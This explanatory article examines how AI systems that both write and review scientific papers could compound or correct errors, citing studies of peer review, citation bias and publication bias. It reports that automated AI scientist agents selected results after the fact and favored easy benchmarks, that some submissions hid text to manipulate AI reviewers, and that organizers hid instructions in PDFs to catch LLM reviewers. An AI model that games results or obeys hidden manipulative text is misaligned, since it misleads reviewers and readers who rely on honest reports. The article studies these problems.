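# Feedback loops when AI systems both write and judge the scientific record

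## How AI came to write and review scientific papers

The scientific record is the body of papers, preprints, reviews and retractions that later researchers draw on. In many fields, authors first post their manuscript as a preprint on a public server such as arXiv, where anyone can read it before other experts have judged it. They also submit it to a journal or conference for peer review. The editors send it to a few researchers who work on similar problems, and these reviewers comment on the work, usually score it, and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that nearly all reviewers are unpaid and many are graduate students or junior staff.

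After publication, other authors cite the paper as support for their own statements. If someone later finds a serious error or fraud in it, the journal can retract (publicly withdraw) it. But copies remain on other people's computers, and so do the statements in other papers that rely on it.

Reviewers seldom repeat an experiment or look up every reference. They mostly judge whether the manuscript is coherent. Critics faulted this process well before AI arrived. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) list low agreement between reviewers and failure to detect major errors among the familiar defects of peer review.

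A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its developers assemble a collection of text, called a training corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. They then usually tune it further on people's judgments of which answers are better. What the model learns is spread across those numbers, so nobody can simply look up which paper a given statement came from. A system that uses retrieval looks up documents when it receives a question and gives them to the model to read before it answers. A preprint posted in the morning can therefore shape an answer by evening, but it can enter a training corpus only when a developer next trains a model.

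### A false claim goes round the loop

In an invented example, a team writing up a study of shift workers' sleep asks a language model to draft the introduction. The draft includes the statement that zinc deficiency doubles the risk of insomnia, which no study in this example has ever found. The model attaches a reference with plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal. The team, whose own data have nothing to do with zinc, leaves the sentence in.

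The manuscript goes to a reviewer who already has four more to review. She gives it to a language model, asks for strengths and weaknesses, and tidies up the output. The review covers sample size and missing controls but doesn't mention zinc, because the sentence about it is in the background material and reads like many true ones. The editor accepts the paper.

The claim can then get back into an AI system in two ways. A developer may train its next model on the paper, and that model then tends to repeat the zinc claim when a student asks about insomnia. Or the student may ask a system with retrieval, which finds the paper and returns the claim with a link. Either way, the student writes that zinc deficiency doubles the risk of insomnia and cites the first paper. That paper exists and contains the claim, so an editor who checks only that references exist will find nothing wrong. After a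 few more rounds, a dozen papers appear to agree on the claim, although none of them measured the effect.

The events in this story could have happened without AI, since scientists were copying one another's unsupported citations long before there were language models. AI may speed up the process. It may also make the people involved less independent, because an author, a reviewer and a student who consult similar models may all miss the same mistake. The team could have looked up the reference, the reviewer's model could have flagged it, and a sleep laboratory could have tested the claim on patients. Whether the loop strengthens errors in practice depends on how often someone makes one of these checks.

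### How much of the writing involves AI

Published estimates of AI's share in scientific writing run from 1% to 89%, mostly because researchers measured different things. Polished text is text that a person wrote and a model then corrected or smoothed. Drafted text is prose that a model wrote from a person's notes or instructions. Fully generated text comes from a model with little human work on the content, and systems such as The AI Scientist produce entire papers this way. These differences matter for the feedback loop because a model has much more opportunity to supply facts when it drafts or fully generates text than when it polishes it.

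The 89% comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who analyzed 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, a public archive of open-access biomedical research. They made no attempt to classify single papers. They started from 379 ordinary words, such as *these*, *potential* and *delves*, that became markedly more common in abstracts after chatbots spread. For each word they took the share of papers containing it in 2018–2022, fitted a straight line to those years, and extended the line to estimate how common the word would now be if people did all the writing. Call that expected share *p*, the observed share *q*, the share among AI-assisted papers *r*, and the fraction of papers with AI assistance *β*. Then

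*q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βr*, and therefore *β* = (*q* − *p*)/(*r* − *p*) ≥ (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

The inequality holds because *r*, which nobody can observe, cannot exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word *these*, against an expected 33%, which gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. A single word gives a weak minimum, but almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one word from a large set, so using the set brings *r* close to 1 and the minimum close to the true value. For full papers, the method gives 77% for all of 2025 and 89% for December. On simulated data, its estimates were within two percentage points of the known answer.

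One paragraph edited by a model can be enough to put a paper among the 89%. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length, they found signs of AI in 68% of those from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and in 32% of those from Methods sections. The share for 2025 was 37% among papers from countries where most people speak English natively and 72% among the rest. That pattern is consistent with many authors using AI only for help with language, though word counts cannot distinguish a paragraph that a model corrected from one it drafted. The estimate also depends on a straight-line extrapolation, which becomes less reliable with each year after 2022. People who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary or deliberately avoid it.

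Figures for fully AI-generated papers are far lower. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 19,490 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. It classed 1% as fully AI-generated and about another 9% as more than half AI-written, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. The gap between this 1% and the 89% for biomedicine is mainly due to different definitions, although the fields also differ.

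Even AI polishing makes papers harder to judge. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI makes articles look polished while their arguments fall short. Editors can no longer rely on clumsy prose as a rough warning sign of careless work.

By late November 2026, mathematicians were disclosing AI contributions in about half of new mathematics papers, *Quanta Magazine* reported in "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (2026). These contributions can include the proof itself, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the biomedical one.

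Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI" (2026), called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and reported more "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions had still risen, to 42,152 in October. Such a cap restrains only the most prolific submitters, so the total can still grow if more people each send one paper.

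### How much of the reviewing involves AI

All these papers need reviewers. The reviewing load has grown fastest in computer science, where conferences review full papers and carry as much prestige as journals. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 submissions for its 2026 round and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each. Hiemstra (2026), in a social media post, gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for the 2027 round and suggested sourly that the papers could go online to feed the models "into model collapse".

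ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers study it more than other conferences. Both reviewers and authors complained during its 2026 round. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes two withdrawals. One group withdrew a paper on brain activity after reviewers found invented titles and a co-author named "Jane Doe" in the reference list. Another withdrew in protest at four rejections that it blamed on AI reviewers. Emi (2025) estimated the share of AI-generated reviews in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) collect several earlier estimates in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, and the table compares some of them with the newer ones.

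| Reviews | What the estimate measures | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several computer science conferences (2024 estimate) | Text that AI may have substantially modified | 6.5–16.9% | Kim and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews with AI assistance | At least 15.8% | Văduva and colleagues |
| *Nature Communications*, 2025 | AI-generated reviews | About 12% | Văduva and colleagues |
| ICLR, 2025 | AI-generated reviews | About 20% | Văduva and colleagues |
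| ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% | Emi |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews with any sign of AI | Over half | daily.dev |
| ICML 2026, AI use banned | Mixed or fully generated reviews | 48% | Kim and colleagues |
| ICML 2026, limited AI use allowed | Mixed or fully generated reviews | 63% | Kim and colleagues |

The ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026 rows rest on Pangram's detector, and detectors make mistakes, particularly on text that a person wrote and a model polished. At ICML 2026, three methods of measuring language model use among reviewers under a complete ban gave very different results. The organizers hid instructions from human readers in the PDF files, directing any language model to include two odd phrases in its review. This trap caught about 1.5% of the reviews. In a later anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted that they had used a language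 model. The detector classified 48% of a sample of reviews as mixed or AI-generated. The trap's figure is certainly too low, because the trap works only on someone who uploads the file and pastes the answer. The survey excluded the people whom the trap had caught, and it relied on respondents to answer honestly. The true share of rule-breakers is probably well above 1.5%, but nobody knows it precisely.

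The survey is also the best source on how reviewers use the models. Half of the 1,311 reviewers who responded had used one. Of these, 74% had used it to polish their own text, 67% to understand the paper and 38% to review related work. Drafting was rarer. Among reviewers allowed limited AI use, 23% had a model expand notes into full text and 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, while 15% asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the rules forbade. One reviewer admitted that the model sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment. Among the responding area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, 47% had used a language model, many of them to summarize the reviews. It is therefore already possible at a leading conference for an area chair to use AI to summarize AI reviews of an AI-assisted paper.

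The first reviews for ICLR 2027 became public in early November 2026 and again drew complaints, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026).

### What the conferences allow

Kim and colleagues surveyed conference and journal rules on AI use in the 2025 and 2026 rounds and sorted them into four groups. Some venues, including the computer vision conferences CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026, banned it outright. Others, including the human-computer interaction conference CHI and the journal *Nature*, allowed help with language only. NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and ACL Rolling Review, in computational linguistics, also allowed help with understanding concepts or checking proofs. ICLR 2026 and a few others prohibited no particular use, but required disclosure and held reviewers responsible for whatever they submitted.

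ICLR has tightened its rules for 2027. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchange with the model. Organizers can then compare the original assessment with the submitted review, and a large mismatch can disqualify the reviewer's own submissions. QIP, a quantum information conference, has milder rules for 2027. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* allows reviewers to use AI if they disclose it, but not as a replacement for their own reading.

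ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires authors to include a section on AI use in every paper. They must report AI help with hypotheses, proofs or the interpretation of results, but ICLR only recommends disclosing its use to draft parts of the paper. The zinc sentence's author could therefore have followed the rule without disclosing the drafting.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers because the reviewer attached to each had broken a no-AI rule they had agreed to. But the rule made little difference to the outcome of review. Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors tolerated AI-assisted reviewing and moved a random tenth of them under the ban. Reviewers and chairs accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores differed by 0.01 points on a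 six-point scale. Many reviewers ignored the ban, and others never used the AI they were allowed, so the trial measures the effect of the policy, and the effect of AI on a reviewer's judgment could be larger.

Conference organizers have begun providing AI tools themselves. AAAI-26 added one labeled AI review to the human reviews of each paper, and NeurIPS is running a 2026 trial that randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or with a language model built into the review site. ICLR offered its 2027 authors a week of private feedback from a Google system before the deadline and did not share it with reviewers (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*).

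### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference held on October 22, 2025, deliberately combined AI authors with AI reviewers. Every paper had to have an AI system as first author, and three AI reviewers assessed every complete submission. Most venues forbid both practices, so researchers tend to hide them, and the organizers wanted a case that everyone could inspect. They describe the conference in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

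The organizers received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored these from 1 to 6. The organizers had tuned the models' instructions until the scores tracked those of human reviewers at past ICLR conferences. The three models still disagreed widely, with average scores of 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.23 from Gemini, and an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. Papers with a mean score of at least 4.0 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. A paper could reach that mean with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others.

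On the seventy-nine papers that did so, GPT-5 and Claude differed from the human score by about one point on average, and Gemini by 2.73, more than half the scale. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" where the human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only their good results. These comparisons cover only papers that the AI reviewers had liked, which tends to make AI scores look generous and leaves out any good paper that the models marked down. The models also found real faults. All three noticed that one paper's abstract and results gave different genes as the main finding, and one model caught a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

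The organizers searched the web for every reference in every submission. They found a match for every reference in 111 papers (44%), while the other 142 had at least one suspicious entry. A missing match does not prove fabrication, and a similar check at ICLR raised many false alarms, but the authors also complained of invented references. Two papers contained hidden text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organizers accepted neither.

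People still made the final choice of 48 papers, and human work seems to have improved a paper's chances. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. For one accepted paper, the biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov had ChatGPT design protein sequences, and his group made two of them in the laboratory and confirmed that one folded as intended. An AI reviewer called the paper "profound", while a human called it interesting, with some lingering questions, according to *At a novel meeting, AI wrote and reviewed the papers!*, a blog's repost of the report in *Science*. The laboratory result is evidence that doesn't depend on either review. The organizers put all the papers and reviews online, where later models can retrieve them or be trained on them.

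### The dispute

On one view, the loop compounds errors. AI authors add false claims faster than anyone can correct them, AI reviewers miss those claims because they are prone to the same mistakes, and the next models learn from the result. Văduva and colleagues add that machine judgment may favor conventional work and lead researchers to tailor their papers to the algorithm. On the opposing view, AI review can improve the record if combined with checks that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as rerunning the code, checking a proof by computer or replicating the study. Supporters can point to King and Worthington, who found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct.

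The two camps disagree on six questions. Does training on AI-written text make later models worse? How many fabricated references reach published papers? Do AI systems repeat published false claims? Do AI reviewers favor AI-written papers? Can screening keep mass-produced papers out? And is AI narrowing what scientists choose to study?

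## The case that errors will compound

People who expect AI to compound errors start by arguing that, even before language models, researchers turned some weak claims in the scientific literature into accepted facts without new evidence.

### How a belief grew out of citations

One detailed case concerns sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists came to believe that β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in patients' muscle fibers and injures them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim and mapped which papers they cited in support.

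Four papers, all from one laboratory, supplied the data behind the belief. Six others contained data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. Twenty-eight had no affected fibers, and the other seven had at most five each, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibers. Yet the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six contrary ones received about two each. Two of the contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the four supporting ones, so loyalty to a well-known laboratory doesn't explain the difference. Authors left out the contrary data, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

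Review articles then multiplied the support for the claim. A paper could cite a review, which cited an earlier review, and so on back to the original data. Greenberg counted every such chain and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold, to 636, compared with 21 for the contrary view. The number of chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553, but this exaggerates how fast belief spread, because chains multiply quickly in any dense network.

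Some statements also changed meaning as they were cited. One team had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation. Another team suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later author cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting this idea, nine of them to papers that contained nothing about timing. The same habits appeared in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained under freedom-of-information law, and some applicants used the belief to justify their proposed research.

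None of this required bad faith. Greenberg suggests that many authors did not know of the contrary data because no review mentioned them, and that a scientist who fails to find something has little more to write about it. He did not test the claim experimentally, but he simulated a network in which every supporting statement also acknowledged comparable contrary findings available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities.

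A single claim can't show how common the problem is, and other cases vary. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in 51 studies of lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread. Their authors cited one another heavily but cited a skeptical paper only twice. The bias was far milder in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that authors in that field were 1.5 times as likely to cite a study that reported harm as one that didn't.

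### Publication bias

Greenberg's neglected papers had at least been published, but many negative results never are, because researchers don't write them up or journals reject them. Publication bias is the resulting difference between published studies and all the studies carried out. Antidepressant trials offer a rare view of this bias because the US Food and Drug Administration kept a register of them. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive. Of 24 negative trials, they published three as negative and recast five as positive.

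Ioannidis (2005) had already argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that small studies, flexible analysis and bias make many individual findings unreliable. But scientists rarely accept a fact based on one finding, so Nissen and colleagues asked whether repeated testing would eliminate false claims. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Readers see only the published tests and don't know that negative results are missing. After each paper, they use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to revise their belief in the claim. Testing stops when belief is close enough to 1 for the community to accept the claim as fact, or close enough to 0 for the community to discard it.

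In the model, a test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β. A published positive result multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and a published negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4, a positive result multiplies the odds by 12 and a negative one divides them by about 2.4.

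If a false claim is tested 200 times, about 10 tests will come out positive by chance and 190 negative. If journals publish all the positive results and a tenth of the negative ones, readers see 10 positive papers and 19 negative ones. Each positive paper multiplies readers' odds that the claim is true by 12, and each negative one divides them by 2.375, so the odds rise by a factor of about 4,500 (12¹⁰/2.375¹⁹). The claim looks established even though most of the published papers contradict it. If journals instead publish a fifth of the negative results, readers see 38 of them and the odds fall by a factor of about 3,000. Nissen and colleagues found that, at these error rates, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The antidepressant researchers published negative trials at just over 10% of the rate for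 positive ones.

Demanding stronger evidence doesn't help when so few negative results appear, because each new paper on average moves readers toward the wrong conclusion, and more papers only make them more certain of it. Selective analysis can also lead readers to accept false claims, even if journals publish every result. If researchers try several analyses and report whichever gives a positive result, the false positive rate (α) may be 0.25 while readers assume it is 0.05.

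The model leaves out several things that protect real science. Researchers lose interest in claims that produce mixed results. Once most people accept a claim, a negative result is surprising and therefore easier to publish. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to the model, far fewer false claims became accepted as facts. A false claim accepted as fact also tends to contradict other facts eventually. Nissen and colleagues meant the model for modest claims that rest on a dozen or two studies, and they reject applying it to questions such as whether smoking causes cancer.

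### What AI could change

Reviewers who can't repeat an experiment have to judge partly by how convincing a paper looks. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, work out how much that judgment is worth. Let T mean that a result is true and C that it looks convincing. Seeing a convincing result multiplies the odds that it is true by

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T).

Making a false result look convincing used to take effort and skill, so few false results did. A language model can do it easily. Let Λ be the probability that a true result looks convincing divided by the probability that a false one does. As false results become almost as likely as true ones to look convincing, Λ approaches 1, and a convincing paper is barely more likely to be true than its hypothesis was before anyone tested it.

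Their example is the use of AI to reconstruct what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. If a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90%, realism has a Λ of about 1.06 and is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead whether the reconstruction can be used to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, a genuine one might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, for a Λ of 90.

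Agreement between papers loses value for a related reason. Ten independent results multiply the odds by Λ ten times, but ten results from the same model share its mistakes and may provide little more evidence than one. The percentages in the example are assumptions. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their warning weakens where an easy independent test exists, such as a proof checker or a prediction about new data.

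AI may also deepen the shortage of negative results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Human authors predicted that something would have no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. For 90.6% of the papers that made such a prediction, none of the models made one. AI judges also rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while human experts gave weak ones low scores.

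Bao and colleagues suggest that the shortage of published null results could reinforce itself. Because null results are rare in the training data, models rarely propose them, and researchers who take ideas from the models then look for them even less. In 39 million papers from medicine and the social sciences, the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing fits, but the analysis can't separate abstracts written with AI from the rest, and the proportion of null statements didn't change when a model was asked to polish older abstracts. The reasoning also has a gap, because a scientist who predicts an effect and fails to find it still has a negative result to publish, whatever the model suggested.

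Fully automated research can introduce selective reporting too. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, tested two open-source systems that run machine learning studies from start to finish. The systems favored easy benchmarks over representative ones and selected results after the fact. In Nissen and colleagues' terms, these practices raise the real false positive rate, α, above the one readers assume. An automated system can also try far more variants than a person can.

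### The null result gap

In *Dead Science Walking* (June 2026), Chauhan tried to quantify the combined effect for AI scientists, which are systems that propose, evaluate and refine hypotheses largely by themselves. The calculation starts from the null result gap (Δ), which is the share of published results that are positive minus the share that hold up when retested. For psychology this is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.92 is close to a figure in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, which cites a 2010 analysis that found over 92% of psychology and psychiatry papers claimed support for their hypothesis. The 0.36 is the success rate of a large collaboration of psychologists that repeated 100 published studies in 2015. Chauhan estimates the gap at about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

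The two psychology figures aren't quite comparable. The 36% comes from repeating published studies, nearly all of them positive, so it isn't the share of positive results among all the studies psychologists run. A replication can also fail because it was too small to detect a real effect. The gap between the figures therefore reflects a mix of unpublished null results, published flukes, and some replications that missed real effects.

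An AI scientist works on this skewed literature in three stages, and Chauhan gives each one a multiplier. Retrieval gets 1.4, because a search brings up prominent positive papers more readily than obscure failures. Generation gets 1.3, because the model tends to turn what it has read into a confident positive story. Automated evaluation gets 1.2, because an AI judge tends to reward such a story. Chauhan calls the product, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18, the amplification index.

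Chauhan then describes four ways in which the process could go wrong, and illustrates the first, "confident rediscovery", with ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, so that resisting one temptation leaves a person less able to resist the next. A search finds the original claim, many follow-up experiments and review articles that treat the effect as real, but it may miss the large 2016 replication, in which many laboratories together found little support. The model writes a plausible proposal for interventions based on ego depletion, and an AI judge rates it highly for its relevance and its many citations, even though no part of the system has made anything up.

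If several AI systems do the same, the result is "ghost evidence accumulation". A dozen proposals and papers on ego depletion seem to agree, and later systems count them as independent even though they all overlooked the same replication. Chauhan considers this the hardest failure to audit, since each paper is defensible given what its author retrieved. In "replication laundering", one system's claim about ego depletion reappears in another's output as a confirmation, though nobody has tested any new participants. Geoscientists write in an open letter, *The Human Guarantee* (2026), that "citation does not constitute replication". They add that an organization with money at stake could use AI to produce misleading papers in bulk, and that careful rebuttals take much longer to write. In "confidence miscalibration", a system reports high confidence in ego depletion, and the mistake is found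 only if someone compares that confidence with the replication record.

Chauhan concedes that these categories are conceptual and that direct evidence for replication laundering is lacking. The multipliers have even less support, because they are Chauhan's rough estimates and were not measured in a working system. Chauhan reports that the conclusion holds with more conservative values, but the product of any three numbers above 1 is also above 1, so this result follows from the assumption that every stage makes the skew worse. An evaluator that searched for failed replications would have a multiplier below 1.

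Multiplying also assumes that the stages act independently. If the search has already missed every failed replication, the later stages have none left to suppress, so 2.18 is too high. If one model runs all three stages, its biases could reinforce each other, so the figure could be too low.

Chauhan uses the index inconsistently, sometimes as the product of the multipliers alone and sometimes as that product times the gap. For psychology, the second version gives 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22, which can't be the size of an enlarged gap because the difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Applying the 2.18 to odds avoids this problem. Odds of 92 to 8 become about 25 to 1, which raises the positive share from 92% to 96% and halves the negative evidence a reader sees, from 8% of the total to 4%.

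### When a false claim spreads

A simple model shows when errors compound and when they fade. Suppose that *k* later manuscripts repeat each published copy of a false claim, and that review stops a share *c* of those manuscripts. Each published copy then leads to *k*(1 − *c*) new published copies. The claim spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

If each paper containing an error prompts three manuscripts that repeat it (*k* = 3) and review stops 80% of them (*c* = 0.8), each copy leads to 0.6 new ones, and the error disappears after appearing in an average of two or three papers. If review stops only half (*c* = 0.5), each copy leads to 1.5 new ones, and the tenth round alone adds about 58 papers. The threshold for *k* = 3 is *c* = 2/3, so a moderate decline in the quality of review can be enough to make a fading error spread. If each copy prompts ten manuscripts,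 review has to stop more than 90% of them for the error to die out.

Correlated errors, the mistakes that different models make on the same items, lower *c* even if no single reviewer gets worse. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the false claims will together catch three quarters, which is enough to stop false claims from spreading when *k* = 3. If both rely on the same model and miss the same claims, they catch only half, and false claims spread.

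*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes closest to measuring *c* for AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The worst AI system caught 30 and the best caught 71, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold for *k* = 3. Together the systems caught 93, so they missed partly different errors, which counts against the pessimists. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Failing to cite a contrary study is also an omission, and probably a harder one to notice, because nothing in the manuscript points to the study.

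Real claims vary widely in *k*. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* points out that a false finding does little harm if everyone ignores it, but can misdirect years of work and funding if it becomes widely accepted. Greenberg's four reviews show how much influence a few papers can have. The model also leaves out replications and retractions, which can reduce *k* after publication.

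Errors can increase greatly without compounding. If AI doubles the number of new false claims while *k*(1 − *c*) stays at 0.6, the literature will contain twice as many false papers, but each claim will still die out. For errors to compound, AI would have to raise *k* or lower *c*, and nobody has measured either for AI-written claims in the published literature. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found little direct evidence on how current papers affect later AI systems. No study had followed an AI-made paper into a later system and from there into a later paper.

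*k* depends on whether training on AI-written text makes models worse (model collapse) and on whether AI systems repeat false claims already in print, including those from retracted papers. It would also rise if AI drew more researchers to the same topics, and so to the same claims. *c* depends on whether AI reviewers are lenient toward AI-written papers and on how well screening keeps out mass-produced ones. Fabricated references give a rough indication of *c* because they are among the easiest errors to check. If many reach print, reviewers are probably missing subtler errors too.

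## The case that AI review can improve the record

A false claim dies out when review stops a large enough share, *c*, of the manuscripts that repeat it. Optimists think AI can raise *c*. AI reviewers may notice errors that busy people miss, and AI may make it easier to run outside checks, which are tests whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. How much AI reviewers could add depends on how well human reviewers do now.

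### What human reviewers miss

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected three quarters of the other's choices. The real committees did better than chance, but whether a borderline paper was accepted depended a good deal on luck.

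Reviewers can disagree about a paper's importance and still agree on its errors, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they miss mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether reviewers catch errors by planting nine major ones in a paper and sending it to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found 2.58 of them on average, or 29%.

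Growing numbers of submissions make the problem worse. *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that a journal near the limit of its reviewers' capacity must accept longer delays or relax its standards. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, therefore proposes comparing AI with the median reviewer, who is tired and unpaid (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*).

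### AI reviews against well-paid experts

King and Worthington chose a harder comparison, taking their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university faculty feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are well paid, work at other institutions and don't know who wrote the paper. The service asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen. The sample covered every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews.

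Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the other, it had a custom prompt and web access, and ran an average of 12.4 searches per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as judge, so that no model graded the output of a model from the same developer.

The judge compared the reviews overall and in up to seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It also scored each review from 0 to 10. Because a model may favor whichever text comes first, the judge compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times.

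The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the judge's preference changed with the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former editors of leading journals, who didn't know which reviews came from a model, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs across the overall rankings and the seven areas.

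King and Worthington also compared the reviews' statements with the manuscripts. For AI reviews written without tools, 57 of 1,039 assessments of these statements found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for human reviews (15.9%). None of the AI reviews cited an invented source. The AI reviews' advantage could have come from length or style, but it persisted when they compared only reviews of similar length, when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and when the judge received the full manuscript.

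King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, or whether AI helps editors decide what to publish. They say more evidence is needed before anyone applies the result outside rapidPeer and the social sciences, and disclose that they helped create and run the service. They also warn that widespread AI reviewing could narrow research perspectives and concentrate influence among a few AI companies.

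Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI judges reason like AI reviewers, and that editors who haven't read a manuscript closely can't judge the scientific depth of a review. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, notes that almost all the papers were quantitative, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. These objections apply less to the accuracy result, which comes from comparing each statement with the manuscript. But that result measures only how often a reviewer was wrong about the paper, so a reviewer could score perfectly while missing every false claim in it. The study therefore supports the view that AI gives authors better feedback, but it doesn't estimate *c*.

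King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official review prompt. Authors would revise their paper in response to the AI's comments, then submit it with the final AI review and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor could then generate a second review with a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases. Turner welcomes AI for the part of reviewing that helps authors, but wants an accountable person to decide what a journal publishes.

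### Other comparisons

King and Worthington summarize a comparison on 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, who also studied medical journals, conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

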